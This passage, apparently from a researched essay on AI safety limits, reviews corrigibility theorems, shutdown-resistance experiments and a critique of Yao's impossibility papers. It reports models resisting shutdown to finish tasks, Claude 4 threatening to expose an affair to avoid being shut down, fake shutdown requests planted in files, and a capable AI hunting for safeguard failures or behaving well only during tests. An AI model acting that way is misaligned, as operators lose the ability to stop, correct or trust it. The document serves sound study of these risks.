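Soares and colleagues had already described a case in which uncertainty doesn't make an AI accept correction. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximize people's inner satisfaction, and it is unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better. It will study the question carefully, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt about the goal, which is what the programmers got wrong.

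### Ranked objectives

Nayebi's proposal in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) is to give an agent five separate objectives in order of priority:

1. Defer to people.
2. Keep the off switch accessible.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid large side effects.
5. Do the task.

The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. For example, if the AI can earn at most 1 point for the task and loses 10 for disobeying an order to stop, no success at the task could justify disobedience. The task's reward must have a maximum, because otherwise a large enough success could outweigh the penalty.

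Nayebi proved that such an agent is exactly corrigible in a single round of an off-switch game in which neither side sees everything. A second theorem covers many rounds and agents that create other agents. It allows for small errors in learning each objective and in planning, and bounds the probability that the agent violates any of the safety requirements. The agent avoids the crane problem because it puts obedience before the task, and that obedience extends to the agents it builds.

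The guarantee depends on learning those objectives accurately, and an error that is small on average could still be large in a rare situation. Soares and colleagues had also pointed out that strict priority is dangerous because an agent that puts its ability to shut down above everything else might waste enormous resources repeatedly checking it.

Nayebi also considered agents that an attacker has modified. No procedure can determine for every such agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility, for the same reason that no perfect harm checker exists. The question becomes decidable when it is limited to a fixed number of steps, and a randomized procedure can then certify safety in polynomial time, though only for those steps.

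### What language models do when told to stop

Experiments on language models began to attract wide attention in 2025. In one, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Thorstad describes a more systematic test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new problem. Partway through, they told the models that the next use of the command would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

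Clearer instructions made a large difference. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused. When the researchers also explained that complying meant continuing to use the command, three leading models stopped resisting altogether. The same happened when the models were told that they would be shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. If the models had been trying to preserve themselves, that explanation should have made them resist more. Thorstad adds that the original test covered a single harmless task, and that one model accounted for most of the resistance that remained after the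 first clarification.

Conflicting or unclear instructions were therefore probably the main cause in this experiment. But the models still bypassed a shutdown script to finish their work, and in an emergency an operator may not have time to find the right wording.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, dealt with some of this ambiguity by letting models check a digital signature to see whether a request came from a trusted operator. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents at work and noted how the model responded. They tested seven models with six different requests at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests based on fixing software bugs, 3.6% based on command-line tasks and 1.4% based on real developers' sessions.

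The next table gives the results for the command-line tasks. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers hid a fake shutdown request in a file or query result that the model read, so the correct response was to keep working.

| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
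| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models could not check who sent a request, those that obeyed real requests more often also tended to obey fake ones. Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests but none of those it could check, which looks more like caution than resistance. An agent that stops whenever a file tells it to isn't usefully corrigible, because an attacker can control it too.

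Doubts about authority don't explain every failure. In the tests based on developers' sessions, 61% of the failures, or a little under 1% of all the tests in this group, came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi, for example, confirmed one request but postponed stopping because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. After a warning that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These stated reasons may not be the real causes, and the models gave no reason in about half of the failures in the bug-fixing tests.

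A 1% failure rate may be tolerable for one coding assistant, but if a company told 100,000 agents to stop, about 1,000 would keep working. The tests also mostly concern the first of Soares and colleagues' requirements. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would get a perfect score if it persuaded its operator never to send a shutdown request.

### Do these models fit the theorems?

No shutdown test has checked all of Thornley's premises, and the evidence on them is mixed. Agents that complete long coding tasks must look ahead and have some patience, which fits some of the premises. The premise about tampering fits the evidence less well, because a single sentence asking for compliance nearly eliminated resistance in o3 and GPT-5. These models seem to give weight to the instruction itself, not just to the results of staying on.

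It is also unclear whether the models have complete or even stable preferences. Before its special training, Qwen3-8B chose the longer run about 99.5% of the time, which is close to a firm preference. Llama chose it 79% of the time, and Thornley treats random choice between options as a lack of preference. To find out whether Llama ranked the two lengths equally or had a gap in its preferences, someone would have to improve one option slightly and see whether Llama then chose it reliably. The wording of a request also matters. In the developers' sessions, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, compared with 6.1% of all requests.

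The models in these tests don't clearly satisfy the premises of the more encouraging theorems either. Many questioned whether a request was genuine, which is different from the uncertainty about what people want that the off-switch game requires. Nayebi's guarantee requires separate, ranked objectives, but the usual training methods combine them into one score.

The mostly obedient behaviour of today's models is weak evidence against Thornley's theorems, because these models may not be the kind of agent the theorems describe. Developers are training models to pursue longer projects more consistently, which could bring them closer to meeting the premises about planning and patience. Whether their preferences also become complete may depend on their training, and Cullen and colleagues' experiments suggest that developers have some choice.

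## How much confidence a claimed limit deserves

A theorem can be correct and still not rule out what people think it rules out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a simple way to allow for this. They were writing about disasters that scientists had called extremely unlikely, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. If a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let $X$ be the event and let $A$ mean that the argument is sound. Then the probability of the event is

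$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A),$$

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The disaster then has a chance of about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

The same formula gives the probability that people can achieve some goal, if $X$ now means that they can achieve it and $A$ means that a given argument about it is sound. An impossibility argument is the extreme case where $P(X \mid A)$ is zero, so the first term disappears and the chance of success depends entirely on the possibility that the argument fails.

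Ord and colleagues group the ways an argument can fail into three kinds. First, the theory behind it can be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from inside. Second, the model, which applies the theory to a particular case, can leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15 because their model ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. Third, someone can make a mistake in the calculation.

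For a claimed limit on AI, the calculation is the proof, and the model is the formal definition that stands in for hallucination, harm or control. The model is usually the weakest part. It was also where the energy limits that designers avoided had failed, because a theorem that assumes nobody repairs the pulses doesn't apply when somebody does.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a proof has a 0.99 chance of being valid, and its assumptions have a 0.3 chance of fitting the real case. If the argument fails for either reason, the goal has a 0.5 chance of being achievable. Then

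$$P(A) = 0.99 \times 0.3 = 0.297,$$

$$P(X) = 0 \times 0.297 + 0.5 \times 0.703 \approx 0.35.$$

The "impossible" goal has about a 35% chance of being achievable. Being certain of the proof would lower this only from 35.2% to 35.0%. Raising the chance that the assumptions fit from 30% to 90% would lower it to about 5%.

The 0.5 is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If it were 0.1, the answer would be 7%, and if it were 0.9, the answer would be 63%. A failed impossibility argument leaves open whether the goal is achievable, so people have to judge by other evidence, such as partial successes or a long record of failed attempts.

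### What a proof checker can settle

Flawed papers are common enough to affect how much confidence a claimed limit deserves. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flaws never lead to a retraction, so the share of flawed papers is probably higher.

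Mathematics written by AI has a similar record so far. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026 and withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is 0.4%, and it counts only the errors people found at once. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), attributes all three withdrawals to a single sign error, which broke an argument in one manuscript. The other two relied on a related construction. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Some changes repaired proofs, while others corrected statements or clarified assumptions.

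A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and assumptions people give it, so it would catch a sign error. A machine-checked proof can therefore bring the 0.99 in the example very close to 1, but as the calculation showed, this hardly changes the conclusion. The checker cannot determine whether a formal definition of hallucination matches what a lawyer means when complaining about an invented court case.

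Checking helps indirectly because it forces people to state every assumption. Critics can then look for one that fails, but someone still has to do so. Von Neumann stated his additivity assumption openly in 1932, and most physicists overlooked the problem with it for decades.

### How quickly reported weaknesses fade

We can also estimate how far to trust a claimed limit by checking how similar claims have fared. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and compared its size at the end of September 2026 with its size in the original paper. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

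| Result | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persisted | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

In 2023, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake, but recent models rarely invent references when given the same prompts. Effects that expired, like this one, lasted about 16 months on average, according to Губайловский's Russian report on the study, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the problem, while one racial stereotype lasted more than three years.

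The headline of that report also states that models flatter people more and more, which goes beyond the evidence. One of the three strengthened findings was that models' praise follows the user's preferences. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies and found that every model gave more reasons for the user's initial leaning than against it, with no trend over time. The two studies measured different things, so both may be right.

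Most of the expired findings were failures of ability, such as miscounting letters, which developers can fix by training a better model, so it would be wrong to give every claimed limit a 44% chance of disappearing within a few years. A theorem covers every system in a stated class, including ones nobody has built yet, so a better model can't refute it. People can escape its conclusion only by finding an error in the proof, refuting a conjecture it depends on (such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis), or showing that an assumption doesn't apply.

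Stephen Turner wrote in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026) that Queen and Zou's own results would probably have become outdated during months of peer review. A valid theorem doesn't become outdated this way.

A more relevant sample would be past impossibility theorems that people used to make practical predictions. Some of those predictions failed, like von Neumann's about energy, and others have held, like Landauer's. But nobody has drawn such a sample at random. Writers choose the famous cases because they are surprising or instructive, so the share of those limits that people escaped is not a usable base rate.

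The Stanford study can test the step from a theorem to a forecast. If someone cites a theorem to explain why chatbots invent references, and newer chatbots mostly stop doing so, the explanation was wrong even though the theorem is still true. Queen and Zou also list structural limits that have weakened but still exist, including the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to infer that B is A.

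### Four questions about one paper

Since there is no good base rate, people have to examine each argument. Four questions cover most of the ways that the limits in earlier chapters of this history turned out to be narrower than they looked:

1. Is the requirement exact or approximate?
2. Who picks the inputs: chance, ordinary users or an adversary?
3. What does the proof assume?
4. What would it cost to escape by dropping an assumption?

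*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes some of the strongest claims about AI safety. It argues that aligning AI through machine learning is a logical contradiction. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down every rule for good behaviour. But to teach a model those rules, Yao argues, they need examples that only someone with a complete list of the rules could produce. Yao offers five "pillars of impossibility" as confirmation: safe systems are too rare to find, too hard to check, impossible to learn from available data and too complex to store, and training for capability works against safety.

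The supposed contradiction doesn't account for people's ability to judge examples without being able to state a rule. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a handwritten mark a 7, but people can label thousands of 7s, and programs have learned from such labels to read postcodes. Those programs still make mistakes, so Yao's argument may count against perfect safety, but it doesn't rule out making a system safe enough by having it learn from examples.

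### Sets with no volume

The geometric argument is that safe systems have "measure zero", which means they take up no volume in the space of all possible systems. A line drawn on a square has measure zero because it has no area, so a point chosen at random from the square will almost surely miss it. Yao concludes that training will almost surely miss the safe systems too, and that to find them "we would need to build a computer larger than the known universe".

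Training can reach a set of networks even if that set has measure zero. The rational numbers, which are the ratios of whole numbers, can be arranged in an endless list. If we cover the first with an interval of length $\delta/2$, the second with one of length $\delta/4$, and so on, the intervals have a total length of at most $\delta$. Since $\delta$ can be as small as we like, the rational numbers have measure zero. Ordinary computers store the parameters of neural networks as rational numbers, so every network ever trained on one belongs to a set of measure zero.

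Training also moves in a direction, unlike a random choice. A program that starts at 2 and repeatedly halves its distance from 3 gets within a millionth of 3 in 20 steps, even though the single number 3 has measure zero. That is close enough if the requirement allows an error that small.

The comparison with rational numbers is limited because there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every number, while safe systems could be far from anything that training produces. The example refutes the claim that a set of measure zero must be impossible to reach, but it doesn't show that safe systems are easy to find.

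Yao's theorem is also doubtful on its own terms. It covers systems with a safety margin of at least some required amount, and Yao accepts in the proof that this margin changes continuously with the parameters. Suppose the required margin is 0.1 and one network has a margin of 0.2. Every network with nearly the same parameters also has a margin above 0.1, and together these networks fill a small region of nonzero volume. The theorem could therefore be true only if no network exceeded the required margin, which Yao doesn't prove.

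In an experiment in the same paper, Yao sampled 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen safety threshold of 1%. If such policies took up no volume, the sample would almost surely have contained none. The share may be far smaller for networks with billions of parameters, but developers don't search for safe policies at random.

Another theorem is meant to extend results about perfect safety to systems with a small error rate. Its proof assumes that every policy that meets a loose tolerance also meets a stricter one. This is backwards, since a train that is at most ten minutes late may still be more than five minutes late. A proof checker would reject the step. The paper describes a check of its core theorems in Lean as "currently in progress".

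### Five arguments or one?

Yao presents the five pillars as independent and each sufficient by itself. Independence would matter a great deal. Ord and colleagues describe a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider that gave three reasons not to fear black holes, each covering a case in which the previous one fails. Black holes as small as the collider might produce should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

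Suppose that each of five independent arguments has a 30% chance of being sound. The chance that at least one is sound is then

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%.$$

If five arguments all rely on one premise that has a 30% chance of being true, the chance that at least one of them is sound is at most 30%. Some of Yao's arguments do share a premise. One theorem in the pillar about learning assumes that safe policies have measure zero, and cites the geometric results as justification. If those results fail, the theorem loses its support, just as three of OpenAI's manuscripts failed because of one sign error.

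### Too hard to check

The claim about checking is better supported, because Yao proves that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. A problem is in the class coNP if a "no" answer has a short proof, and here a single harmful input proves that a policy is unsafe. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and none has a fast general method unless P equals NP.

The proof turns a logical formula with $m$ true-or-false variables into a policy that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and harmfully on the others. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all $2^m$ inputs, so anyone who could quickly check every policy could also quickly check every formula. The argument is standard and sound, but it is a worst-case result about arbitrary policies, so it does not rule out designing policies that are easy to check.

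The proof runs into trouble when Yao applies it to approximate safety. A formula with $m$ variables might be false for only one of its $2^m$ inputs, so the checker has to distinguish an error rate of zero from an error rate of $2^{-m}$. The proof therefore works only for tolerances below $2^{-m}$. Yao says that a tolerance of one in a billion falls within this range "for any sufficiently complex system", but $2^{-m}$ shrinks as systems get more complex, so that tolerance is within range only when $m$ is 29 or less. A computer can check a formula with 29 variables by trying all of its roughly 540 million inputs.

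For larger systems, this proof gives no reason to think a tolerance of one error in a billion is unachievable. It can still be hard to tell whether a borderline system meets that tolerance. But if a system handles 3 billion random inputs from ordinary use without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below one in a billion. At 1,000 inputs a second, the test takes about 35 days. Testing this many inputs requires an automatic way to recognize failures, which may not exist for something like harmful advice.

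### The best defence of the paper

Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases may be rare and answers that a highly capable AI would look for them. It isn't "randomly sampling from the input space", so its average error rate is a poor predictor of what it will do. The more capable it is, the better it will be at finding the one input in a billion on which a safeguard fails. It might also behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

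This is a serious argument, and it concerns the second of the four questions, who picks the inputs. If the AI picks them, a low error rate on random inputs is weak evidence that errors will be rare on the inputs it picks.

But the argument assumes that the AI is already working against its safeguards, which is what alignment researchers are trying to prevent. It supports the narrower conclusion that people shouldn't rely on random testing to contain a capable and hostile system. It doesn't show that training a non-hostile system is impossible.

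Yao names three ways forward: limit what AI systems can do, accept a risk that nobody can rule out by proof, or design systems that are safe by construction. The third may take longer and produce less general systems, since nobody yet knows how to do it for a general-purpose AI. This advice is reasonable and doesn't depend on the claim that safe systems have measure zero.

### What each mistake costs

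If people believe in a limit that doesn't exist, they may abandon safety work that would have succeeded. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) argues that no useful neural network can be safe. Universal approximators are networks that, if large enough, can come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function. Yao reasons that they can therefore imitate functions that behave catastrophically, and that any useful one must do so. The paper also calls interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a network, self-defeating, and it says the same of using AI to help with alignment. People who accept the argument might abandon both.

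The reasoning is mistaken because what a type of network can represent doesn't determine what a particular network does. For example, a general-purpose computer can run a harmful program, but it does no harm while running only a calculator. A laboratory that closed its interpretability team because of this argument would lose the team's work for no benefit.

The opposite mistake is to rely on a guarantee that doesn't hold. Ord and colleagues give the example of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. Its safety case relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have hit the Earth and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this argument. Only people on a surviving planet can look back at its history, so they would see the same record even if most planets had been destroyed.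 Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and still found the risk tiny.

Avoiding the two mistakes requires different levels of confidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a research project costs 1 unit and would prevent 20 units of harm if its goal is achievable. The project is worth funding if its chance of success is above 5%. Suppose also that a company would gain 1 unit by deploying a system that depends on the same goal, but people would lose 100 units if the safeguard failed. Deploying the system is worthwhile only if the safeguard has a more than 99% chance of working.

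In the earlier example, there was a 35% chance that anyone could build a working system. That is enough to justify the research but far too low to justify deployment, and the chance that a particular system works must be lower still. A person can therefore doubt an impossibility argument and support research that would be hopeless if the argument were right, but still refuse to rely on the results until there is much better evidence.

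*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people should take a warning seriously on weaker evidence when the possible harm is greater. It compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials, and the launch decision still had to be made on rough estimates.

One objection is that a big enough imagined disaster would then justify banning almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues address a similar worry, that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. Yao's defence does describe a plausible mechanism, in which an AI searches for the rare inputs on which its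 safeguards fail. Developers have reason to guard against that even if none of the five pillars holds.
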